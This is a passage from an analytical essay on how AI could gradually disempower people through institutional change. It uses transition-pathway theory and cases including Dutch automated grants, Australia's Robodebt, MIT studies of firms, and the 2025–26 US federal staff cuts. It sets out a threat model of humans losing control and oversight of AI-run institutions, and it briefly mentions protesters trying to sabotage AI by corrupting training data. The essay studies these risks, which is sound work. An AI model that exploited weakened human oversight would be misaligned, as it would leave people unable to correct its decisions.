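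Partial solutions had been developing elsewhere. Canneries, meat packers and steelworks had experimented with overhead conveyors and endless chains since the 1860s. In the 1870s, small battery-driven motors ran dentists' drills and jewellers' lathes. Factories first used electricity for lighting and for fans that cleared away dust, and in the early 1890s clothing makers and printers began to power machine tools with electric motors.

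Electric motors' share of industrial power rose from 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909, but this rise is a poor guide to how factories worked, because an owner could use a motor to turn the old shaft and leave everything else in place. Factories changed more when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work. Industrial engineers, an increasingly influential profession, argued for layouts that kept materials flowing. Steel and reinforced concrete made larger buildings possible. Ford combined these changes with the assembly line at its Highland Park factory in 1913, and fully realised the new system at River Rouge in 1920.

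Ford's system of mass production combined mostly existing elements in a new way. A factory owner who bought a fan in 1890 was not choosing mass production, and an inspector looking for a revolution in manufacturing in 1899 would mostly have found steam engines and belts. Geels and Schot describe this as a change in production, but it also has implications for control. Once the factory layout set the order of the work, the engineers who planned the layout had more say over the work, and the semi-skilled and unskilled workers at the machines probably had less.

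### Parts and the links between them

An analyst needs a way to tell a new part from a new architecture. Geels and Turnheim (2022), in *Conceptualising Socio-Technical System Reconfiguration*, adapt one from research on product design. They ask whether an innovation improves or replaces the core parts of a system, and whether it changes the links between them. This gives four kinds of change, shown here with examples from the invented benefits agency:

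| Kind of change | Parts | Links | In a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular incrementalism | Improved | Unchanged | Caseworkers get a faster records system |
| Modular substitution | Replaced | Unchanged | A model writes the letters that caseworkers used to write |
| Architectural stretching | Improved or kept | Extended | The agency connects its records to the tax office's |
| Architectural reshaping | Replaced | Changed | The model drafts decisions from tax and hospital records, and caseworkers see only the claims it flags |

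Modular substitution can be partial, as when a power station burns some biomass with its coal, or complete, as when a heat pump replaces a gas boiler. It can also be a switch between two established systems, such as from coal to gas.

A change of one kind can trigger another. Wind and solar power can replace coal as a source of electricity, but their output varies with the weather, so grid operators also need batteries, back-up capacity and customers who will change when they use power. These further changes are more likely in a tightly coupled system, where changing one part forces changes in others. In a loosely coupled system, the parts connect only through their inputs and outputs, so a manager can replace one without disturbing the rest.

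A benefits agency may look more loosely coupled than it is. On an organisation chart, a caseworker receives a claim and produces a decision, and a model can do the same. The chart leaves out her phone call to a doctor whose report makes no sense, and her warning to a supervisor that a new form is confusing people. If the agency replaces her with a model, it loses these links without having decided to cut them.

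Researchers have come to regard substitution as the exception partly because they now study whole systems. Geels points out in *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* that the electricity system includes a grid and customers as well as power stations, so replacing every coal plant would be only part of its transition. A researcher who studied only power stations might still report a substitution, so some of the shift in view comes from the choice of what to study. The shift is therefore not evidence that AI-based rivals will rarely defeat human-run institutions.

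### Rules that change without open replacement

The architecture includes rules as well as equipment, and rules can change a good deal without anyone repealing them. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- In layering, people add new rules to the old ones without removing any.
- In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change, so the rules have different effects, and nobody updates them.
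- In conversion, people use existing rules for a new purpose.
- In displacement, new rules take the place of old ones, either openly or because people gradually stop following the old ones.

Suppose the benefits statute requires a caseworker to decide every claim. Managers add a target of 120 claims a day, which is layering. The requirement then drifts, because parliament expected caseworkers to read the files, but under the target "deciding" comes to mean approving a model's draft. Supervisors have always reread one decision in twenty to protect claimants. If they start using these checks to find caseworkers who depart from the model's drafts too often, they have converted a safeguard into a way to enforce the model's output. And if staff settle doubtful claims by looking up what the model did last time, its past output displaces the minister's guidance, even though that guidance still exists.

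The statute has not changed, so a better way to detect a shift in practice is to take one rule, ask several caseworkers how they handled it in their last ten claims, and compare their answers with what staff did before the model was introduced.

In their account of climate policy, Geels and Turnheim use only layering. They expect governments to begin by adding climate goals to older ones for energy and transport, and they warn that such additions achieve little if they remain isolated. The warning probably also applies to an agency's AI ethics policy if the daily target stays in force.

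### Dutch student grants and speeding fines

The same sequence took place in public administration long before language models. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it in two Dutch agencies. The paper starts with the officials whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, who deal with citizens directly and have real discretion over what each citizen gets.

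Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could pay for his own education.

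In the mid-1960s, the department bought computers to store information and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it. Standard decisions required fixed categories, which required standard information from every applicant. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. A person looked at an application only if the student objected. From about 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear as well.

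Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could hear the case. Then a new law and a new computer system automated most of this process, from the roadside camera to a fixed penalty. A driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might have paid less before, but under the new law the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine.

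Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion moved to the people who design the systems. Somebody has to define a statute's vague terms before a computer can apply them. The designers of the student grants system, for example, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. Courts could still correct the designers, and an administrative court later rejected this interpretation, but only after the software had applied it to everyone.

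Citizens may not have been worse off. Whether someone could sew no longer affected the decision, and parliament's rules were applied more exactly than when officials could bend them. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on the system too heavily. This is discouraging for an agency whose caseworkers approve drafts, since it suggests that partial automation can be worse than either full automation or none.

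To make designers accountable, Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament review how agencies translate laws into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let people in unusual circumstances get a human assessment. The first two proposals assume that the rules are written down. An agency that uses a language model can publish the instructions it gives the model, but nobody has written a rule for most doubtful cases, so even the designers may not know how the model will handle those cases.

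### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a small addition can do when it shifts the burden of proof. The tax office recorded people's annual income, but entitlement to benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. When the tax office's records disagreed with the benefits agency's and the recipient did not explain the difference, the agency spread the recipient's annual income evenly across the year and used the fortnightly average to calculate a debt.

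Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months, then stops work and claims benefits for the other six. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings through the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

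According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs benefits, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions, from a "manual intervention process" to online ones. It looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so a recipient might need five-year-old payslips. Some people could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress.

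In the terms used above, the agency layered averaging onto a law that still required it to establish a real debt, and converted annual tax records to a use they were unsuited for. No AI was involved, and the calculations were simple. The architecture changed because recipients now had to disprove debts that nobody had properly established.

According to Mortgage Business, between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some went without food, and some took their own lives.

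The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Oversight bodies held several inquiries, and a tribunal struck down averaging in many individual cases, as described in Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued for another three years. A Senate inquiry, *Accountability and justice*, asked why it had taken the courts to end it.

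In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020, the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, which led to a second settlement of A$475 million in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, receiving an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

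The tribunal's members could cancel one person's debt, but this did nothing for the next person who received a letter. An analyst applying the test of who can reverse a decision should therefore ask separately who can stop the process that produces it. In Robodebt, staff who might have looked at a payslip had lost control, but ministers and senior officials could have stopped the process at any time. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) lists "ministerial incompetence" among its subjects.

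### AI in offices since 2023

Recent evidence on AI at work comes mostly from companies. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 firms in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Armstrong and Shah's team interviewed the people in charge of AI at these firms between 2023 and 2025, and spoke to workers where it could.

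The firms mostly used AI to solve problems they already had, as one would expect from the theory. They wanted to speed up near-routine tasks, such as answering customers' common questions. As the firms introduced AI, their employees did less of the work themselves and supervised more of it. Lawyers reviewed clauses that software had found or drafted, and some customer service staff monitored customers' conversations with a bot. Armstrong and Shah compare these employees to machinists who went from operating a mill by hand to overseeing one that runs a program.

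Three of their observations suggest changes in the links between parts as well as in the parts:

- Some firms used AI to predict what colleagues in other departments would say, which saved a round of consultation. One financial firm worried that its teams were working together less.
- Firms increasingly bought AI tools instead of building them, so expertise became concentrated among the vendors.
- Vendors added AI to software that firms already used, and neither the firm nor its workers had any choice about adopting it.

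Workers also make many additions without a decision by management. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports on another MIT study, in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. A manager mapping how work passes through her department could easily miss much of it.

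Whether the new supervisors are in control depends on how closely they can supervise. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in a position paper, described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), that people pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions, and that prolonged automation can erode the skills they need to supervise it. They don't measure these effects, but their argument is consistent with the errors that Dutch officials made when a system did part of their work.

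Armstrong and Shah found only gradual change, with no significant layoffs or major restructuring of work. They judged agents to be a modest step beyond older office software that clicks through routine tasks. Most of these firms were therefore still closer to transformation than to reconfiguration, judged by their architecture. But the firms were only beginning to discuss agents when the research ended, and Armstrong and Shah warn that large, established companies would be slow to show major change even if it were coming.

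### How well the pathway fits gradual disempowerment

Of the four pathways, reconfiguration seems closest to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each step makes sense to the person taking it, organisations carry on, and people end up with less influence. The Dutch grants office underwent a similar change over about thirty years. Ministers and parliament approved the new rules and paid for the computers, but Bovens and Zouridis call the process "insidious" because nobody openly debated whether the overall change was desirable. Substitution is easier to notice because a newcomer has to take work from people who can object.

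Robodebt fits this pattern less well. It was sensible to check tax records against benefit claims but not to calculate debts from averages, and officials who took legal advice seriously would have stopped. An analyst who assumes every step was reasonable may excuse people who should have known better.

In each of these cases, control passed to other people, such as engineers, system designers or ministers. For the pathway to end in disempowerment, those people would have to lose control too. This could happen if AI takes over the design work. A software engineer who approves code written by an AI is in much the same position as a Dutch grants official around 1980, who was responsible for decisions that he mostly accepted by pressing a button. This second step is under way at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, though people still lead most of the research and development.

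In the public cases, a large caseload and a wish to save money were enough to start the process without competition. No rival was threatening to take over Dutch student grants or Australian benefits, so an agency with no competitors can still be reconfigured. But the lack of competitors made the change easier to reverse. Australia could abandon averaging without losing its benefit claimants to another country, whereas a company that gave up a cheaper process might lose its customers.

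### When incumbents keep control of the architecture

Organisations can keep control of the parts they add. One technology company in the MIT study used a language model to summarise and sort customers' questions, but not to write the replies, because nobody could predict its exact output. Older software sent a fixed answer to each type of question. The company had set this limit on the model's role and could presumably change it later. Another firm, which sells office equipment, kept building its own AI tools for customer support when most others were buying theirs.

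Armstrong and Shah found that similar tools led to different jobs depending on how employers used them. Firms varied so much that Armstrong and Shah reject the idea of AI as an outside force to which managers can only react. This is good evidence that managers had choices in the early years, but weaker evidence that they will keep those choices, because many of the interviewees were managers, who have reason to describe themselves as in charge, and because a firm that buys all its tools may lose the knowledge it needs to rearrange them.

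The Swedish breast screening trial is a stronger case because its records show people using their control. Health services decided which images needed a second reader, and radiologists overruled the software hundreds of times. Ford also planned its own factories, even if its workers lost out. Incumbents seem to keep control of an architecture when someone among them understands how its parts fit together and has the authority to change it.

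To find out whether a benefits agency still controls its architecture, an analyst can list the links between its parts that have changed in the past two years. For example, medical reports may now go to the model before a caseworker sees them, or supervisors may have stopped meeting caseworkers to discuss difficult claims. For each link, the analyst should find out who decided on the change, whether that person expected its effects, and what it would take to reverse it. If the agency can name someone who made the decision and has since reversed a similar one, it is probably still in control. It is probably not in control if staff can say only that the change came with a software update or that the meetings just stopped.

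## De-alignment and re-alignment, in which the old institution breaks down first

On the de-alignment and re-alignment pathway, an institution fails before anything is ready to replace it, whereas in a reconfiguration it keeps working while people change its parts. Geels and Schot expect this failure when sudden, heavy pressure hits a system from several sides at once. Problems mount faster than the incumbents can solve them. The incumbents lose faith that they ever will, stop spending money on improvements and stop defending the system.

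In this pathway, outsiders and some diversifying incumbents bring forward several half-developed innovations, whereas in a substitution a mature rival would fill the gap. With the old rules gone, nobody knows which qualities a replacement should have, and the backers of each innovation make competing claims. The innovations coexist for a long time until one gains momentum and a new system forms around it. Geels and Schot compare this to the extinction of the dinosaurs, after which mammals spread from small niches into the places the dinosaurs had left. They also caution that a new system may never form.

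Substitution ends in much the same way as de-alignment and re-alignment, so an analyst has to tell the two apart while the change is under way. The best clue is how the incumbents behave. Under substitution they fight back, as the builders of sailing ships did when they responded to steam with bigger hulls and more masts, whereas under de-alignment they have lost faith in the old system and hardly try to defend it. A benefits agency that stopped training caseworkers, with no plan for who would decide claims in five years, would look like a case of de-alignment.

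### From horses to cars

Geels and Schot illustrate the pathway with city transport in the United States. In the late nineteenth century, American cities were spreading, immigrants were arriving, and the middle classes had more money and free time. Horse-drawn transport coped badly with these changes. Journeys became too long for horses, hygiene campaigners objected to the dung in the streets, and horse-tram companies complained about the cost of keeping thousands of animals.

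These companies and the electric utilities backed electric trams. In 1890, 16% of American street railways were electric, 70% used horses and 14% used steam. By 1902, 97% were electric.

Private travel was more open. People toured the countryside on bicycles, and three kinds of car each found a small market. Electric cars served as taxis and took the wealthy for drives in the park. Petrol cars were popular for racing and touring, while steam cars appealed mainly to enthusiasts. Annual sales changed sharply within five years:

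| Type of car | Sales in 1900 | Sales in 1905 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric | 1,575 | 1,425 |
| Steam | 1,681 | 1,568 |
| Petrol | 936 | 18,699 |

Petrol cars had 86% of the market by 1905, though an observer in 1900 might reasonably have ranked them behind electric and steam cars. Almost all of their growth came from new buyers, since combined sales of electric and steam cars fell by fewer than 300. Geels and Schot attribute much of this growth to the popularity of touring. In 1908, Ford's Model T gave the industry a dominant design, and mass production cut its price from $850 to $360 by 1916. Tram ridership began to fall in the mid-1920s. A powerful road lobby backed the car, and Americans built drive-in cinemas and out-of-town shopping malls for drivers.

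Geels and Schot call their own example of this pathway a mix of it and two substitutions. In the pure form, no innovation dominates early on, but the electric tram took over the street railways within twelve years and later lost its passengers to the car. The tram stage also resembles transformation as Geels and colleagues later redefined it, because incumbents supported the new technology. This pathway probably has the weakest historical support of the four, since the case Geels and Schot chose for it only partly fits.

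The horse-tram companies still wanted to run trams, but they had lost faith in horses. Something similar could happen in a human-run institution if a ministry stopped believing that caseworkers could do the job. The agency might well survive, but the caseworkers would be replaced, as the horses were.

### The cuts to American federal agencies

The United States federal government is probably the best place to look for such a breakdown now. In 2025, the president directed agencies to shrink. Nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies that year and about 127,000 joined, according to figures in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. By January 2026, these agencies had over 11% fewer employees than in December 2024. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by about 1% and the Department of Education by more than 45%.

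Agencies have since refilled some posts (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). The government's personnel office disputes the count of 20,600 and says that about 85% of the people who left under these programmes were not replaced.

GAO attributes the cuts to the directives, not to AI, but officials presented AI as part of the remedy. FedScoop reported that in May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers an "AI boom" would partly make up for the losses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

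GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, found that the cuts had set back the agency's AI work. The IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, but 61% of them were still in development. In January 2025, one technology team was supporting 11 of these projects. By May, half the team had left, and the agency had paused or suspended support for 10 of the 11. A research group lost 63 people who had worked on AI. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three quarters of its staff, including contractors.

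The agency's AI also depended on people outside computing. An official told GAO that the IRS might never use one model that helps choose tax returns to audit, because the agency might have nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits would also produce less of the data on audit results that the agency needs to train its models and update them when tax law changes. AI that learns from the work of an institution's staff depends on them in a way that cars did not depend on horses, so breaking up the old institution can delay its replacement.

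Staff may also have slowed the adoption of AI. *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), a Brookings commentary on the efficiency drive that Elon Musk led for its first four months, suggests that employees who saw AI as a threat to their jobs may have quietly blocked trials, though it gives no count of such cases. It also notes that many AI specialists were recent recruits, still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss.

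Taxpayers' use of the IRS's AI chatbots and voice bots grew from just over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025. The filing season ends in April, but about 65% of 2025 departures across government came in the second half of the year, so the staff cuts can hardly explain the growth. Session counts also don't measure how many taxpayers got a useful answer.

### Who answers the phone at Social Security

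The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, is the closest real counterpart to the invented benefits agency. It lost about 7,500 employees, or 13% of its staff, in the year to January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* by CBPP, a think tank critical of the cuts.

Automated systems handled nearly 2.9 million of the agency's calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to an inspector general's audit reported by Fox News. About 25 million calls that year ended without the caller getting any service. The agency has said that a bot handles nearly 41% of its calls, according to KFF Health News, which also found complaints about the bot on the agency's Facebook page. The audit's count of automated calls may include older phone systems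 that use no AI, and answering a call is very different from deciding a claim.

The agency also had to move people to the phones. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) describes reassignments in the summer of 2025, when field offices already had 13% fewer staff than in October 2024. Waiting times fell, but the inspector general did not examine what happened in the field offices. Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (2026) reports that hundreds of employees faced permanent reassignment in December 2026, which the agency linked to its telephone workload. Part of the need came from higher demand, since the agency handled 65% more calls in 2025 than in 2024. Even so, the agency would have had less reason to move people if software had fully replaced the staff who left.

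For other agencies, the evidence consists mostly of officials' statements. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) quotes the agency's chief information officer as saying that nearly 200 AI agents were already running autonomously there. The number alone does not show which decisions the agents are allowed to make. *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that a Treasury unit was recruiting technology staff again while promoting AI.

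*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an Agriculture Department official, speaking at a conference in October 2026, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He would still give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people involved. The Agriculture official's view is one person's opinion, but his reason for dropping the human in the loop was a shortage of staff, not the reliability of the AI.

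### How far the cuts fit the pathway

The cuts resemble the beginning of this pathway more than its later stages. They were large and sudden, and agencies lost staff, contracts and leaders at the same time. The IRS lost about 40% of its technology staff and 80% of its executives in a year, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

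But the president lost faith in the agencies more than the people running them did. His orders count as landscape pressure in a study of the IRS alone, but in a study of the whole federal government he is one of the incumbents, and a later president could reverse the orders. The laws on taxes and benefits also stayed in force, and no new system has formed around AI or anything else. Most of these agencies are probably still running a weakened version of the old system. The Department of Education, which lost nearly half its workforce, is a more likely candidate for a real breakdown.

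In one sense, the cuts showed strong human control, since an elected president drastically changed these agencies within a year. But they also made future control harder. The IRS plans to use more AI and has far fewer people to oversee it, so its officials will find it harder to notice or undo mistakes.

### When people expect AI to take over

Incumbents can lose faith in an institution before events justify it. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which even a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He argues that people will likewise respond to AI as they interpret it, and that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave this out. For example, whom the public blames for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

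From this he develops the idea of a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold at which advances in AI transform society. A social singularity is a break in society caused by the expectation of this threshold, possibly long before AI reaches it. People act as if the threshold were close, and their response is strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it. The prediction may then turn out to be false because people who believed it acted to prevent the outcome.

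By extension of Jedlička's argument, expectations could also break a single institution. Suppose students stop training as caseworkers because they expect AI to take the job. Experienced staff leave while they can still find other work, and the ministry sees no point in replacing them. The agency then fails for lack of staff, even though AI still can't do the work. The American cuts are at most a partial example, because nobody has shown that hopes for AI motivated them. But Bessent's promise suggests that such hopes made the cuts easier to defend.

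Jedlička also expects organised conflict, possibly between a bloc of people whose living depends on AI and a bloc of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers of the nineteenth century. He points to hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, but grants that current protests are too small to stop its spread. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His view is therefore hard to test, because a decade without unrest would be consistent with it.

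### Whether resistance could succeed

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition will overcome resistance even after a breakdown. Somebody still has to do the failed institution's work, and whoever can start soonest has an advantage. Training a caseworker might take a year, while a ministry could rent a model within weeks. A movement that brought down a partly automated agency might therefore see it replaced by a fully automated one. A country that prevented this would have slower services than its rivals.

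The American evidence gives this answer little support so far, since Social Security moved staff to answering phones and other agencies rehired workers. But much of that evidence dates from 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. A government that made similar cuts in 2027 could hand more of the work to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt, as they already assume. This reply is weaker if the breakdown comes soon, while governments still need soldiers and police who are willing to obey. As Jedlička reads them, they also expect AI to keep people too content to revolt. Jedlička accepts that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

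### Breakdown, open choices and new lock-in

If an institution does follow this pathway, people are likely to lose control of it abruptly and in public. In the invented benefits agency, this might begin when a debt crisis leads the government to dismiss half the caseworkers within one winter while claims double. Claimants would wait months for an answer. The tribunal could do little for them, because it can only overturn decisions the agency has already made.

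Then there would be a period of real choice. Town councils might hire the former caseworkers, a vendor might offer a model that decides claims in minutes, and the tax office might propose a flat payment that requires hardly any decisions. People would disagree about how to compare these options, and the measure they chose could settle the outcome. A minister who looked at claims decided per week would favour the vendor, while one who looked at successful appeals might favour the councils. Claimants and former staff could have more influence than they had for years before the crisis, provided they organised in time.

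One mixed historical case is a poor guide to how long a period of competing alternatives lasts. Americans could choose among several kinds of car in the 1890s, but petrol cars were far ahead by 1905, and the Model T settled the design in 1908. A government with a growing pile of unpaid claims would probably choose much faster.

Lock-in would set in again after the choice between the vendor and the councils. If the vendor won, doctors and charities would adapt their paperwork to its model, and the former caseworkers would have found other jobs by the time the model's faults became clear. Lock-in would also protect the councils if they won, because they would have trained staff, local supporters and a legal duty to decide claims. A vendor that came back two years later with a better model would have to overcome all of these.

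## How pathways change and spread between institutions

Placing an institution on one of the four pathways describes only a few years of its history. The invented benefits agency could buy a model to draft letters, reorganise its casework around the model three years later, and lose the work to a licensed company before the decade ended. Classifying the case as transformation would be correct in the first year but badly wrong by the time the company took over.

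The agency's path also depends on what happens elsewhere. If other employers need fewer workers, more people claim benefits and fewer pay tax. The finance ministry then presses the agency to cut costs, whatever the agency's officials think of AI.

### A sequence under mounting pressure

Geels and Schot (2007) expect the pathways to follow one another in a particular order when pressure takes the form of disruptive change, which starts slowly and keeps building in one direction:

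1. Incumbents see a moderate problem and deal with it from their own resources. If this works, the result is transformation.
2. If the problem gets worse, incumbents become more willing to adopt symbiotic innovations, and transformation turns into reconfiguration if these change the basic structure.
3. Meanwhile, the same pressure encourages outsiders to develop radical alternatives. If it keeps growing, the earlier improvements look inadequate and incumbents begin to lose faith. The result is substitution if an alternative is mature by then, and de-alignment and re-alignment if none is.

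An institution reaches a later stage only if its earlier responses fail. If, for illustration, each of the first two responses had a 50% chance of solving the problem, three quarters of institutions would never reach the third stage.

There is little evidence for the full sequence. Geels and Schot illustrate each pathway with a historical case, but they only suggest that climate change might produce the full sequence in transport and energy in future decades. They also stress that the steps are not automatic.

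Incumbents who seem to be steering AI well, such as the Swedish radiologists, could be at the end of a successful transformation or at the first stage of a longer sequence. Their competence today is consistent with both. Which it is depends in large part on whether the pressure on them stops. Dutch cities had largely dealt with their waste once they had sewers, and a health service that can read all its mammograms has dealt with its shortage of readers. A software firm that catches up with its rivals, however, may have to do so again when the next AI model comes out. The benefits agency is somewhere in between, since it can clear a backlog, but a finance ministry that has seen one saving of 10% may well ask for another.

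### Shifts that come from fights over rules

Geels and colleagues rely less on outside pressure. In their account, groups fight over which technologies to use and what the rules should be, and a transition changes pathway as one side gains or loses ground. An election, an accident or an unexpected fall in costs can strengthen either side. Geels and colleagues compare these shifts with the history of the welfare state, in which rapid growth alternated with consolidation or stagnation.

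Some shifts between pathways follow the predicted order. Between 1960 and 1980, Dutch greenhouse growers added gas heating, artificial lighting, watering systems and new vegetable breeds, which together changed how the whole industry worked. Others go the opposite way, as when incumbents buy the newcomers and turn a substitution into a transformation. A substitution can instead become a reconfiguration if incumbents win rules that keep the old technology going beside the new one. People can also block a shift. When the German government proposed lower payments for renewable electricity in 1997, metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined the wind and solar associations in a large protest, and parliament rejected the proposal.

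The two accounts are compatible, since pressure can start a conflict that politics then settles, but they call for different evidence. An analyst using the earlier account to study the benefits agency would mostly track its backlog, its budget and public confidence in it. If she used the later one, she would also track bills, contracts, court cases and lobbying. She would also expect similar agencies in two countries to diverge, because Geels and colleagues think constitutions and policymaking styles affect what each group can do.

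A shift may protect incumbents without helping to preserve human control. If an established law firm bought an AI-based rival, its partners would keep their clients and their position. They would also own a tool that does their junior lawyers' work, and those lawyers might be no better off than if the rival had won.

### How change in one system reaches another

Transitions researchers used to study one system at a time and treat everything outside it as landscape. More recently, they have begun to trace the links between systems. Some links are flows of resources, such as the electricity that an electric car takes from the grid. Others are things that two systems share, such as a company, a technology or a rule. Researchers distinguish several forms of interaction, including these four:

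| Form of interaction | In energy and transport | With AI in institutions (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Oil platforms and hydrogen plants want the same clean electricity | A benefits agency and a bank want the same few people who can test a model |
| Symbiosis | Petrol cars create demand for oil, and oil keeps the cars running | The agency's model uses tax records, and the tax office uses the agency's fraud findings |
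| Integration | Combined heat and power plants join electricity to heating | One platform handles benefits, tax and housing |
| Spillover | Norway's success with electric cars encouraged it to electrify ferries and buses | A hospital copies the agency's practice of having staff approve drafts |

These links can slow a transition as well as speed it up. So many Norwegian projects wanted clean electricity that they had to queue for a grid connection. A tribunal that rejected a model's summaries would give the benefits agency a reason to keep staff who can write their own. Dependence can also be unequal, since the agency may need its vendor far more than the vendor needs it.

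Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with three much larger systems, the economy, culture and the state. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on changing policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more people and earn more. They call this mutual reinforcement, in contrast to the common expectation that the three systems will keep one another in check, for instance when a government regulates a market.

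The argument that loss of human control spreads between institutions is about influence, whereas transitions researchers mostly trace resources, organisations and rules. Their research also gives a reason to expect friction between systems, which differ in their laws, habits and timetables. Analysts can easily mistake a common cause for mutual reinforcement. If companies and ministries both adopt AI because it is cheap, both will change at the same time even if neither has influenced the other. To show reinforcement, an analyst would need to find, for example, that a company's gains from automation paid for lobbying and that the lobbying changed a rule.

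### From less work to less influence

One loop in the disempowerment argument runs through work and taxes. It has four links:

1. AI reduces the need for human labour.
2. Workers receive a smaller share of income, and the state gets less of its revenue from taxing work.
3. Governments have less reason to heed citizens.
4. Governments do less to protect people's jobs and incomes, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

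The first link has weak support so far. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers, though there were signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). He also saw evidence that AI was raising demand in some sectors and creating new occupations (IANS, *US*, 2026).

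Employers' own explanations for layoffs suggest a larger but erratic effect. They attributed 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced from January to October 2026 to AI, according to 方's (2026) Taiwanese news summary, *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. The October figure was only 1,265, less than a tenth of the monthly average for the previous nine months. Employers may also prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales because it makes them look better. Even if all these attributions are accurate, the cuts attributed to AI over the ten months equal less than 0.1% of American workers.

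The second link appears to have much stronger support. The labour share, which is the proportion of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is at a record low in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure for businesses outside farming. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, give earlier ones:

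| Period | US labour share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since 2010 | mostly 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The share has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000. At least 7 of those points were lost by the time it settled into its 2010s range, long before companies could buy a language model to do office work. AI may have contributed to the recent fall, but it can't explain most of the decline. AI could also lower the share without replacing any workers, because the firms that sell chips and computing power are making large profits. Crosby notes that corporate profits as a whole rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026.

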